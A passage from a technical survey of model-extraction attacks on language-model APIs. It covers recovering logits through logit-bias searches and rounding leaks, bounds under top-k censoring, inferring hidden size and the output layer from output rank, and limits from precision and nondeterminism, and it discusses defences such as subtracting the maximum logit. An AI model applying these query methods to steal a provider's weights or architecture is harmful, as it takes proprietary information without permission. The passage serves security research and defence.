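Twenty-three bits is about seven decimal digits, roughly the full precision of a 32-bit floating-point number. The k-per-call method achieved about three and a half digits, and the top-1 method fewer than two.

In theory, the k-per-call method needs 0.2 queries per logit, but it took more than three times as many because it often had to repeat a query with a different bias. With top-5 access, the reference-token method was far more precise and used fewer queries, even though the reference token takes up one of the five places in every answer.

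These results apply to the APIs of early 2024. OpenAI added logprobs to its main chat interface on December 15, 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). On March 3, 2024, it stopped the logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs, a change that a developer worked out in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. Slower searches that used only the returned tokens remained possible. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't support logprobs.

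The methods still work on any API that offers the kind of access OpenAI withdrew, such as one that runs vLLM with its "processed" setting and lets users set a logit bias.

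## Recovery when only tokens or unbiased top probabilities are returned

Even without logprobs, a user can measure the gap between any two logits by applying logit biases and seeing which token the model outputs. However, the best known method takes about 15 times as many queries as the reference-token method does with top-5 logprobs.

### Finding the bias that makes a token win

Morris and colleagues measure one token at a time, using greedy decoding. The model returns a token once the bias added to it exceeds the gap between its logit and the top token's. The user finds this gap by binary search, checking whether each bias makes the model return the token and so halving the range in which the gap can lie.

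In the four-token toy model, token 3 has the top logit of 3 and token 4 has a logit of −2, so the gap is 5. Suppose the user knows only that the gap is below 100. The API returns token 4 when the user adds a bias of 50, 25, 12.5 or 6.25 to its logit, but returns token 3 when the bias is 3.125. After these five queries, the user knows that the gap is between 3.125 and 6.25.

If the gap is known to lie in a range of length B, finding it to within an error of ε takes log2(B/ε) queries. For B = 100 and an error of 0.001, that is 17 queries per token, or 1.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000. The searches for different tokens are independent, so they can run in parallel. Morris and colleagues' version doesn't require B in advance, because it starts with a tiny bias and doubles it until the token becomes the most likely one.

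Carlini and colleagues point out that if a token's logit trails the top logit by more than the largest permitted bias, the user can narrow the gap further by also lowering the logits of the top tokens.

Once the user has every gap, softmax turns them into probabilities. A user who wants the probabilities of only a few tokens can combine their gaps with the top token's unbiased logprob, as Nazir and colleagues describe. If token i needs a bias of β to become the top token, then log p_i = log p_top − β. For token 4 this gives −0.412 − 5 = −5.412, as before.

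An alternative to the search is to sample many replies and count the tokens. Morris and colleagues tested both on a simulated API running Llama 2 and found that the search produced useful logits in fewer queries. Sampling almost never produces the unlikely tokens, whose probabilities contain much of the information.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) also uses these comparisons, to check how confident a model is when it answers A or B. A bias of 50 on both letters keeps the API from returning any other token, and the returned letter shows whether the model's score is above a chosen threshold. In 4,000 test queries on four models, the API always returned A or B, and the letter always matched the true logits.

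### Biasing many tokens at once

Searching for one token at a time wastes information, because each query has only two possible outcomes. If the user biases several tokens and the API returns token k, then

z_k + b_k ≥ z_j + b_j

for every other token j. One query therefore gives a whole set of linear inequalities.

Suppose a user of the toy model knows only that the logits of tokens 1, 2 and 4 are each between 0 and 8 below token 3's. The user adds 4, the midpoint of that range, to all three. The logits become 6, 5, 3 and 2, and the API returns token 1. Token 1's original logit is therefore at most 4 below token 3's, and this gap is no larger than the gaps for tokens 2 and 4.

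The midpoint for token 1 is now 2, so the user adds 2 to token 1 and 4 to the others. The API returns token 2, so its gap is also at most 4. The third query adds 2 to tokens 1 and 2 and 4 to token 4. The API returns token 1 again, so token 1's gap is at most 2, and token 4's gap is at least 2 larger than token 1's.

After each query, Carlini and colleagues combine all the inequalities to find the smallest and largest possible values of each gap. This amounts to finding shortest paths through a network, which a computer can do quickly for the 300 tokens that OpenAI let users bias at once. For a larger vocabulary, they repeat the process in batches.

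A weakness of midpoint biases is that they make some answers far more likely than others. If each gap is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, each biased token has an even chance of overtaking the original top token. With 300 biased tokens, the original top token has only a 1 in 2^300 chance of still being returned, though that answer would be useful because it would put a lower limit on every gap at once.

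Carlini and colleagues therefore chose smaller biases. For 300 tokens, each bias is only 1.9% of the way up the token's range, so each token has a 1.9% chance of overtaking the top token. The top token stays on top with probability 0.981^300, or about 1 in 301, the same as if all 301 tokens were equally likely to be on top.

| Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
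|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens, midpoint biases | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

The balanced method needs the fewest queries of the three and is the most precise, but it is less precise than the reference-token method, which achieved 23 bits.

### How few queries could be enough

Carlini and colleagues also calculated a minimum cost for any search of this kind. They assume that each logit is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length B, independently of the others. Finding one logit to within ε means choosing among B/ε possible values, which takes log2(B/ε) bits of information. Finding all v logits takes v times as much. Each answer is one of v tokens, so it can supply at most log2(v) bits. The number of queries must therefore be at least

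v·log2(B/ε) / log2(v)

If the user can bias only N tokens at a time, log2(N) replaces log2(v). For N = 300, each answer gives at most about 8.2 bits, so with B = 100 the minimum is 0.81 + 0.12·log2(1/ε) queries per logit. For 18 bits of precision (ε = 2^−18), the minimum is about 3.0, and the balanced method's 3.7 is about a quarter above it. A search that tests one token at a time gets at most one bit per query, so it would need about 25 queries per logit for the same precision.

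Real logits don't fit the assumptions. Most probably cluster around a typical value, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, and a search could exploit that. Low rank also means they aren't independent. With a hidden size of 4,096, someone who already knows the output subspace needs to measure only about 4,096 gaps. At 3.7 queries each, that takes about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000.

### How rounding reveals the common shift

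In exact arithmetic, none of these searches can reveal the common shift, because it never changes which biased logit is largest. In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed that with rounding, the shift sometimes does change which one is largest, so a user can work out the original logits from the returned tokens alone.

For example, suppose a computer stores three significant decimal digits, so it can store 99.3 but rounds 100.3 to 100. Two tokens have logits of 98 and 96, and the user adds 2 to the first and 4.3 to the second. The sums are 100 and 100.3, which tie after rounding. If both logits were 1 lower, the sums would be 99 and 99.3, and the second token would win. The outcome changes even though the gap between the logits is 2 in both cases.

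Computers store numbers in binary, so the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. In the common 32-bit format, the gap is 2^−19 between 16 and 32, and 2^−18 between 32 and 64. Chen and Gong's example compares the logits (30, 28) with (29.875, 27.875), which give identical probabilities. In each pair, the user adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4 + 3·2^−21 to the second's.

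| | Logits (30, 28) | Logits (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| First token's sum | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token's exact sum | 32 + 3·2^−21 | 31.875 + 3·2^−21 |
| Second token's rounded sum | 32 | 31.875 + 4·2^−21 |
| Result | tie | second token wins |

Above 32, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 8·2^−21 apart, so the extra 3·2^−21 rounds to zero. Below 32, they are 4·2^−21 apart, so it rounds up to 4·2^−21. If ties go to the first token, the API returns a different token for each pair of logits.

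To turn this into a measurement, the user needs to know roughly where the logits lie, for example between 16 and 32. The method then has four steps:

1. Two queries choose the tokens. The first has no bias and returns the top token. The second lowers that token's logit so that the API returns another one.
2. Up to 23 queries find the gap between the two logits by binary search, leaving two possible values one rounding step apart.
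3. Three queries find which token wins ties, which also settles the gap.
4. Up to 24 queries find the top token's logit.

In the last step, the user guesses a value p for the top logit and chooses biases that would bring both tokens to exactly 32 if the guess were right. The user also adds a tiny amount to the token that loses ties. If the logit is below p, both sums fall below 32, where the finer spacing preserves the added amount, and that token wins. If the logit is p or more, the coarser spacing can remove the added amount, so the other token can win.

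The results above 32 follow a pattern that repeats every four steps. Three queries find the position in the pattern, and up to 21 more search through every fourth candidate. The total is at most 52 queries, or 49 for negative logits. Chen and Gong proved that, after the first step, any method with two possible answers per query needs at least 46 queries in the worst case, so their method is close to optimal.

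One original logit and all the gaps between logits are enough to calculate every other logit. The common shift also contains some information about the output matrix W. Centring the logits removes the average row of W, but that row can be recovered from the original logits.

### Tests, assumptions and a remedy

Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 public models from seven families, with 14 million to 4 billion parameters. They used 64 prompts per model, for 704 cases in all. They preset one range for each model and recovered both logits exactly in all 504 cases where the logits were inside the range. In the other 200 cases, the method gave a wrong answer 103 times and no answer 97 times.

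They then used saved logits to try 34 ranges and up to eight pairs of tokens. This recovered 632 cases with no wrong answers. The remaining 72 needed biases above 100, and raising the limit recovered those too.

The figure of 52 queries therefore applies only to someone who already knows the range. Chen and Gong's full search on GPT-Neo took an average of 2,428 queries per prompt. They also tried a narrower search, covering only two ranges, on Qwen3-0.6B running on three serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It recovered both logits for all 128 prompts on each program, with an average of about 119 queries. Half of those prompts were not used to develop the search.

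Storing the logits in a less precise format doesn't prevent the leak if the software still adds the biases in 32-bit arithmetic. It shortens the search, because each logit has fewer possible values. For logits known to be in bfloat16, the limit after choosing the tokens falls from 50 queries to 15.

The method does depend on several conditions:

- The API has to use greedy decoding with a fixed rule for ties.
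- It has to accept finely graded biases. If it rounded them to bfloat16, no query could distinguish the two pairs in the example.
- The biases have to be large enough to move the logits across a power of two. With a limit of 100, a user can move a top logit of 400 only between 300 and 500, and there is no power of two in that range.
- The logits have to stay exactly the same from one query to the next.

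The last condition may be the hardest to meet on a commercial service. Servers process several customers' queries together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the logits. When Chen and Gong varied the batch size, the logits of one small model changed by up to five rounding steps. The method succeeded for all 16 prompts at batch sizes of 1 and 4, but the recovered logits differed between the two sizes for 15 of them.

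Repeating queries helps if the API sometimes returns the wrong token at random. In simulations with 10% of answers wrong, 17 of 2,520 attempts succeeded when each query was sent once, and 2,502 succeeded when queries were repeated. Repeating them took about 243 answers per attempt. But repetition can't recover a fixed value if the logits keep changing. Chen and Gong ran all their tests on computers they controlled, so they don't know how many commercial services have this leak.

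The proposed remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all the logits before adding any bias. Both (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) then become (0, −2), so nobody can distinguish them with later queries. Most software already subtracts the maximum when it calculates softmax, to avoid very large exponentials, but doing so after adding the bias is too late. In an experiment with 38,968 comparisons between shifted versions of the same logits, the original software returned different tokens in 2,578 of them. Subtracting the maximum before adding the bias reduced this to zero, while subtracting it after adding the bias made no difference.

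The change had little effect on ordinary use. It altered none of the chosen tokens in 9,216 tests with random biases, but it altered 369 of 3,168 when Chen and Gong set the biases to produce near-ties. Providers would also need to check settings such as repetition penalties, which can depend on the shift common to all logits. The change hides only that shift, so a user could still measure the gaps between logits.

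### Top-k logprobs without a bias

If the user can't set a bias, or the API never lets it affect the returned logprobs, repeating the same prompt won't reveal any more tokens' logprobs. The user must work out what the k returned logprobs imply about the rest. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much remains unknown.

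With ordinary logprobs, the user knows the exact probabilities of the top k tokens and can subtract their sum from 1 to get the total for all the others. No hidden token can be more likely than the k-th, but the user can learn nothing else about the hidden tokens from the returned numbers alone. In the toy model with k = 2, the user sees 0.662 for token 3 and 0.244 for token 1, so tokens 2 and 4 share the remaining 0.094, which could be split between them in any way.

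Nie and colleagues measure this uncertainty by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. They prove that two distributions consistent with the returned logprobs can differ by at most the hidden total, here 0.094. For large vocabularies, the maximum difference normally equals this total.

The uncertainty is greater if the API returns only relative scores, so that the user doesn't know the total. In that case the maximum distance is exactly

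U = (v − k)·e^τ / (Z + (v − k)·e^τ)

Here τ is the lowest returned score and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the returned scores. The formula allows for the extreme case in which every hidden token also has score τ. For the toy model, U is 0.350.

Nie and colleagues calculated both quantities for a version of Qwen3-0.6B they had fine-tuned on mathematics. U averaged 0.908 with k = 20 and was still 0.809 with relative scores for 100 tokens. The hidden probability, which is the relevant quantity for APIs that return ordinary logprobs, averaged only 0.176 with k = 20.

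A user who knows the model that the provider fine-tuned can narrow the possibilities. If fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, U falls from 0.908 to 0.492 at k = 20. But this assumption is risky, because even a limit of 5 was too low at 21% of the positions that Nie and colleagues checked in their model.

Hiding most of the distribution also doesn't stop someone from copying what a model can do. Nie and colleagues studied a model whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had risen from 4.0% to 44.6% after fine-tuning. They trained copies of the original model on different kinds of output from the fine-tuned one. Training on top-k probabilities for the same kind of problem recovered 12% of the improvement, training on full logits recovered 56%, and training on the fine-tuned model's written solutions recovered 96%.

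The result also treats logprobs as real numbers, but computers can store only certain values. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used this in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* to find the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. In bfloat16, for example, every logit between 16 and 32 is a multiple of 0.125. The logprobs are the logits minus an unknown constant, so the method adds different constants to the logprobs until all 20 sums are values that the format can represent. More than one constant may work, but finding one is strong evidence for the format. They concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16.

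Nie and colleagues calculate their limits one position at a time and ignore any structure in the logits. They note that low rank could reduce the uncertainty, and the toy model is an extreme example. Someone who knows W can use the gap between tokens 3 and 1 to find that h_2 = 1, and then use token 1's probability of 0.244 to find that h_1 = 2. These two values determine all four probabilities, so the uncertainty falls from 0.094 to zero. But for a model with a hidden size of 4,096, 20 logprobs give only 20 equations for 4,096 unknowns, so even someone who knew W couldn't generally find the hidden state from them.

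## Finding the hidden size and the output layer

A user who can recover full lists of logprobs needs only a few thousand of them to find a model's hidden size, d. The same lists give the output matrix W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues recovered both from two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20 in total, and found the hidden sizes of three others.

### Counting independent outputs

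The user sends n different prompts, recovers the logprobs for each, centres them and stacks the results into a matrix. All centred logits lie in the output subspace, so the rank of this matrix can't exceed the hidden size d. It equals d if the prompts produce at least d independent hidden states and the centred output matrix also has rank d. Trained models nearly always meet both conditions.

Three prompts for the four-token toy model show how the count works. The user sees only the last column.

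| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, −2 | 1, 0, 2, −3 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 2, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, −2 | 2, −1, 1, −2 |

With prompts A and B, the singular values are 3.92 and 1.61. Neither is close to zero, so the hidden size could be 2 or anything larger. Adding prompt C gives 4.77, 2.30 and 0. The third value is zero because C's centred logits are A's minus B's. More prompts would only add more zeros, so the hidden size is 2.

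Carlini and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were large, but with more prompts, the number of large values stayed at 2,048. Rounding errors kept the rest slightly above zero, but the drop after the 2,048th value was still clear.

The user doesn't need to know d in advance. Finlayson and colleagues add one output at a time until the rank stops rising, and find that about 1,000 more outputs than d are enough to show the drop clearly. The prompts can be very simple, and for their tests on Pythia models they used single-token prompts.

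### Why a subset of the tokens is enough

Leaving out some tokens is the same as deleting their rows from W. If the remaining rows still have rank d, the remaining logits still span d dimensions. In the toy model, tokens 1 to 3 have the logits (2, 1, 3), (0, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 1) for the three prompts, and the third vector is still the first minus the second.

The subset must contain more than d tokens. With d or fewer, the number of tokens would limit the rank, and the user couldn't tell whether the hidden size was larger. A user working from logprobs needs one more token because of the common shift.

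Measuring only a subset of the vocabulary takes far fewer calls. Suppose the hidden size is 4,096 and the user collects outputs for 5,000 prompts. At four logprobs per call, measuring a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 125 million calls, while measuring a subset of 5,000 tokens would take 6.25 million.

### Recovering the output matrix up to G

To recover the output matrix W, the user needs the logits for every token. If we put the toy model's logits for prompts A and B side by side, with one row per token, we get W·G, where the columns of G are the two hidden states.

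| Token | Row of W | Row of W·G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |

The user has the last column but doesn't know G. Someone who starts from logprobs gets a centred version of that column, because logprobs lack the common shift.

In exact arithmetic, any d independent outputs would do. Carlini and colleagues collect more than d and combine them, which reduces numerical error. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix of outputs Q, with one column per prompt, as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the independent directions, Σ contains the singular values, and V records how the directions combine to form each prompt's output. Since Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states,

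UΣ = QV = W(HV)

The user can compute UΣ, which is therefore W·G with G = HV.

More queries of this kind can't remove G, because a second model with the output matrix W·G and the hidden states G⁻¹h would give the same outputs for every prompt. For prompt C, the second model's hidden state is (1, −1) instead of (2, −1), but multiplying it by the last column of the table gives the same logits, 2, −1, 1 and −2.

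Carlini and colleagues proved that a transformer without normalisation layers can always be rewritten in this way, because the changes to each layer's output weights cancel the changes to the next layers' input weights. Normalisation depends on a vector's length, so in a transformer with normalisation layers, only rotations and reflections cancel exactly. This makes it possible in principle to narrow G to a rotation or reflection, but no further from the outputs alone.

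Knowing how the provider stores W might help identify G. If each weight has only 4 or 8 bits, almost every choice of G would produce a matrix with values that the format doesn't allow. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding the right G belongs to a class of problems that is NP-hard in general. No known efficient method solves every case of such a problem, though particular cases might be easier.

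### What W·G is good for

W·G preserves every linear relationship between the tokens. In the table, row 3 is the sum of rows 1 and 2 in both matrices, and row 4 is minus row 1. Anyone who has W·G therefore knows the output subspace and can work out which token rankings are possible. Finlayson and colleagues note that a customer could also use it to find tokens that can never rank first. Someone with W·G can also take any new output and compute that prompt's hidden state in the changed coordinates, G⁻¹h.

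W·G does not preserve lengths or angles. The rows for tokens 1 and 2 are at right angles in W but about 63 degrees apart in W·G, so someone who has only W·G can't use the angle between two tokens' rows to judge how similar the tokens are in the model. The individual entries of a row or hidden state have no meaning either.

Someone who has only the output layer W cannot run the model, because they lack all the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state. In OLMo 2 7B, W contains about 6% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, but they considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted precise information about a deployed transformer.

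### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried both procedures on six models whose weights they could check.

| Model | True hidden size | Estimated hidden size | Error in recovered W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
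| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

Five of the six estimates are correct or off by one. The exception is GPT-2 Small, which barely uses 11 of its dimensions.

The last column is the root-mean-square difference between the true and recovered entries, after choosing the G that made the two matrices match best. An attacker couldn't choose G this way, since it requires the true W. For comparison, the difference between the true weights and a randomly initialised matrix is about 0.02. Choosing the best G can't explain the close match, because for LLaMA 7B, 4,096 random directions would cover only about 13% of a 32,000-dimensional space, and fitting them to W would reduce the error by 7%.

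A user can also tell from the outputs which of the two usual normalisation schemes a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the hidden vector's entries before rescaling, which removes one dimension. It then usually adds a learned constant vector, which restores the dimension. If the user subtracts the average output over all prompts, this constant cancels and the rank falls by one. Root-mean-square normalisation doesn't subtract a mean, so the rank stays the same. This test correctly classified the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, though it needed some numerical adjustments for models with less than 32-bit precision.

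### OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tested five production models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of W·G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

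OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues published the first three because OpenAI had retired those models, but withheld the GPT-3.5 sizes at OpenAI's request. Finding ada's size took fewer than 2 million queries, and finding each GPT-3.5 model's size took fewer than 40 million.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering W·G only for ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 against the real weights. For the other three models, the researchers only estimated the cost of the attack, to protect the weights. The normalisation test also showed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm. The researchers couldn't run this test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted the data for them.

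### From hidden size to parameter count

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers, who had no confirmation from OpenAI, guessed that the hidden size was 4,096.

There are two reasons to think the hidden size is 4,096. Developers traditionally choose powers of two, and 4,096 is 2¹². Corrupted outputs can also raise the measured rank but can't lower it. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would raise the measured rank from 4,096 to 4,600.

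The first reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has 1,600. The raw range also contains 4,608, which is 9 × 512 and would be a convenient size for a model. The second reason explains how the estimate could be too high, but it isn't evidence that 504 outputs were bad. OpenAI's confirmation doesn't settle the matter, because the number it confirmed is secret and applies to other versions of the model.

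Finlayson and colleagues then reasoned that most known transformers with a hidden size of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so GPT-3.5 Turbo probably uses a similar number for each token. This estimate is much less certain than the measured hidden size, because the rank of the outputs gives no information about the number of layers. A standard transformer with L layers and hidden size d has roughly 12·L·d² weights, not counting the token matrices. If d is 4,096, that is 6.4 billion weights for 32 layers and 12.9 billion for 64.

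The estimate is even less reliable for a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has a hidden size of 4,096 but about 47 billion parameters, of which it uses about 13 billion per token. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 Turbo could have far more parameters in total if it has this design.

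### Measuring size through a more restricted API

Ellis and colleagues estimate depth as well as hidden size, using an API that returns only the chosen token's logprob and accepts no bias. Their method, NightVision, relies on the fact that a subset of the tokens is enough:

1. Find prompts after which the model could produce almost any token. Strange mixtures of emoji, Braille, mathematical symbols and other scripts work well.
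2. Sample each prompt many times at a temperature of 2, recording each token and its logprob.
3. Keep a set of tokens that appeared after every prompt, dropping prompts that covered too few tokens.
4. Estimate d from the resulting table and round it to a multiple of 128.

The table needs at least d prompts and more than d shared tokens, so the sampling takes many calls. For models with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

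The results are also much less accurate than those obtained with a logit bias. On 32 open models, the average error in the hidden size was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. To estimate the number of layers and parameters, Ellis and colleagues measure how long the model takes to produce its first token, which depends on the number of layers, the hidden size and the length of the prompt. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when the estimate of the hidden size was accurate.

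A ranking of the whole vocabulary can also reveal the hidden size, without any probabilities. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, found this while testing a possible defence on Mistral-7B. For each prompt, they drew a random number for every token from a bell curve and sorted the numbers into the same order as the logits. The singular values of these numbers still showed the hidden size, probably because the logits roughly follow a bell curve themselves, so the sorted numbers closely resemble them.

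### Completing a list from about d values

Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the output subspace to get later lists of logprobs with fewer measurements. Once a user has d independent full outputs, they can complete each new list by measuring about d logprobs.

Suppose a user of the toy model has full outputs for prompts A and B. For prompt C, the user has only the logprobs of tokens 1, 2 and 3, which are −0.362, −3.362 and −1.362. Subtracting token 1's logprob from the others removes the common shift.

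| Log-ratio to token 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Token 4 | −4 | 0 | unknown |

Column C must be x times column A plus y times column B. The first two rows give −x + 2y = −3 and x + 2y = −1, so x = 1 and y = −1. The missing entry is therefore −4, and token 4's logprob is −0.362 − 4 = −4.362, which is correct.

For a model with v = 100,000 and d = 4,096 and an API with k = 5, Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800 calls per list, compared with 25,000 to get every value directly with the reference-token method. However, the 800 assumes that each call gives five values, as in the less precise k-per-call method. The reference-token method gives four, which would raise the 800 to about 1,024. If both counts use the same method, the number of calls falls by a factor of v/d, or about 24. For Pythia 70M, whose hidden size is only 512,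 the factor is about 100.

The user first has to collect 4,096 full lists to form the basis, which takes 102.4 million calls and costs $512 at GPT-3.5 Turbo's prices. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the cost would rise to $2,724 if the API randomly returned one of four slightly different versions of each output.

After that, each new list costs about half a cent instead of 12.5 cents. This saves about 24,000 calls per list, so the basis pays for itself after roughly 4,270 more lists. Most individual users don't need that many, but the basis works for every prompt, and anyone can reuse it until the provider changes W. Solving thousands of equations can magnify small errors in the measured logprobs, so a careful user would measure some extra tokens and fit all the measurements together.

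### Attempts to go beyond the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer, because the layers below it aren't linear. Research from 2025 and 2026 has recovered parts of other layers, but only with access that commercial APIs don't offer.

Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the outputs don't contain most of the missing information. In a toy network with a hidden size of 64, the inputs to one layer varied in only eight dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in that layer's first matrix could change without affecting any output. This share, 87.5%, is the fraction of dimensions in which the inputs didn't vary, so it could be much smaller in a real model. But some changes are undetectable in any network, such as adding two neurons that always cancel each other out.

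The recovered hidden states did contain some information about the layer below. They spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface with only about eight, the same number as the inputs. Singular values can't detect this surface because they measure only the dimension of the flat space that contains it.

Attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, are easier to recover if the user can feed in any vectors. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studied a simplified setting and noted that the work had no immediate implications for deployed models. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extended this work to layers that add up the results of several attention heads working in parallel.

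The method sends one altered vector followed by m copies of another vector. As m increases, each head's attention to the altered vector falls at a rate that depends on the head's weights. With H heads, the outputs for 2H values of m are enough to separate the heads' contributions. Recovering all the heads takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 2.1 billion for 32 heads and d = 4,096. The proof assumes exact outputs, and the basic method covers a single attention layer. An API user, by contrast, can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and sees the result only after dozens of layers.

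*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) recovers weights from feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The method makes small changes to a layer's input and measures how the output curves. In small image classifiers, 8,193 queries were enough to recover the directions of the first matrix's rows, with an average cosine similarity above 0.91 to the true directions. But the method requires choosing the layer's input directly and reading its raw output. Someone with W·G can compute the final hidden states in changed coordinates, but can't choose the input to an internal layer.

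In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) replaced the missing layers instead of extracting them. They recovered W·G from distilGPT-2, a small open model, and kept it fixed while training new layers to imitate the original model's outputs. They didn't need to know G, because the new layers can learn to produce hidden states in the changed coordinates.

The six-layer copy had a perplexity only 7.3% higher than the original's. But the original's perplexity in this test was 1,826, which is extremely poor for ordinary English text, so coming close to it is weak evidence that the copy is useful. The method also requires the API to return more than d logits per query, meaning at least 769 for this model.

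## How precision, nondeterminism and architecture limit rank inference

In exact arithmetic, a model's outputs satisfy their linear equations perfectly, and their rank gives the hidden size. Real outputs contain rounding errors, and an API can return different numbers for the same query. These problems usually just mean that the measurement requires more queries. But some models change the logits after multiplying by the output matrix W, which can make the measurement impossible.

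### How rounding hides small singular values

Rounding shifts each logit by a small amount unrelated to the columns of W, so each new output adds a new direction. A matrix of 5,000 rounded outputs has rank 5,000 even if the hidden size is 4,096, because the last 904 singular values are small but not zero. A user can detect one of the model's real directions only if its singular value is above this noise floor.

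Only errors made during or after the multiplication by W raise the rank. If rounding in an earlier layer changes the hidden state from h to h′, the logits become Wh′, which still lies in the output subspace.

We can make our own rough estimate of the noise floor by assuming that the rounding errors are independent. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit in this range moves it by up to 0.0625. The standard deviation of the error is 0.125/√12, or about 0.036. For n outputs and v tokens, the largest singular value of a matrix of such errors is about

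0.036·(√n + √v)

With 5,000 outputs and 100,000 tokens, this is 0.036 × (71 + 316), or about 14. The table shows the same calculation for other number formats. In the names of the two 8-bit formats, the number after E is the number of bits for the exponent, and the number after M is the number of bits for the digits after the leading 1.

| Format | Gap between neighbouring values from 16 to 32 | Estimated noise floor |
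|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0000019 | 0.0002 |
| FP16 | 0.016 | 1.7 |
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 14 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 2 | 220 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 4 | 450 |

A floor of 14 is low for a matrix with 500 million entries. A direction that changes a typical logit by x has a singular value of x·√500,000,000, or about 22,000x, which reaches 14 when x is about 0.0006. That is nearly 60 times smaller than the rounding error on a single logit. A direction this small can reach the floor because it leaves a consistent pattern across the whole matrix, while the rounding errors mostly cancel out.

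Collecting more outputs makes the real directions easier to distinguish from noise. Doubling the number of outputs from 5,000 to 10,000 raises the singular values of those directions by about 41% but raises the noise floor by only 8%. Measuring only a subset of the tokens saves many calls but makes the real directions harder to distinguish. With 5,000 outputs and only 5,000 tokens, a direction must change a typical logit by about 0.001 to reach the noise floor.

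The assumption of independence is only roughly right, since similar prompts can produce logits that round the same way. The 32-bit figure is too low for a real model because it leaves out the errors from summing the thousands of products in each logit.

### Why GPT-2 Small seemed to have 757 dimensions

Rank inference can underestimate a model's hidden size when the model barely uses some of its dimensions. GPT-2 Small has a hidden size of 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757 from its outputs. They then collected the model's final hidden states for 10,000 queries and found only 757 directions there too, so the way they recovered the logits hadn't caused the error.

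They then ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, and all 768 directions appeared. About a dozen had singular values far below the rest, and the errors of the less precise arithmetic had hidden them. (The paper describes that arithmetic as 32-bit in one place and bfloat16 in another.)

A rank measurement therefore gives the number of dimensions that a model noticeably uses, which can be smaller than its hidden size. Corrupted outputs raise the measured rank, and Finlayson and colleagues suspected this had happened when they measured at least 4,600 dimensions for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

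The inferred rank can also depend on the rule for separating real singular values from noise. Carlini and colleagues placed the cutoff at the largest ratio between neighbouring values. Yang and colleagues instead discarded values no larger than the rounding error they expected, which depends on the number format.

### Finding the number format

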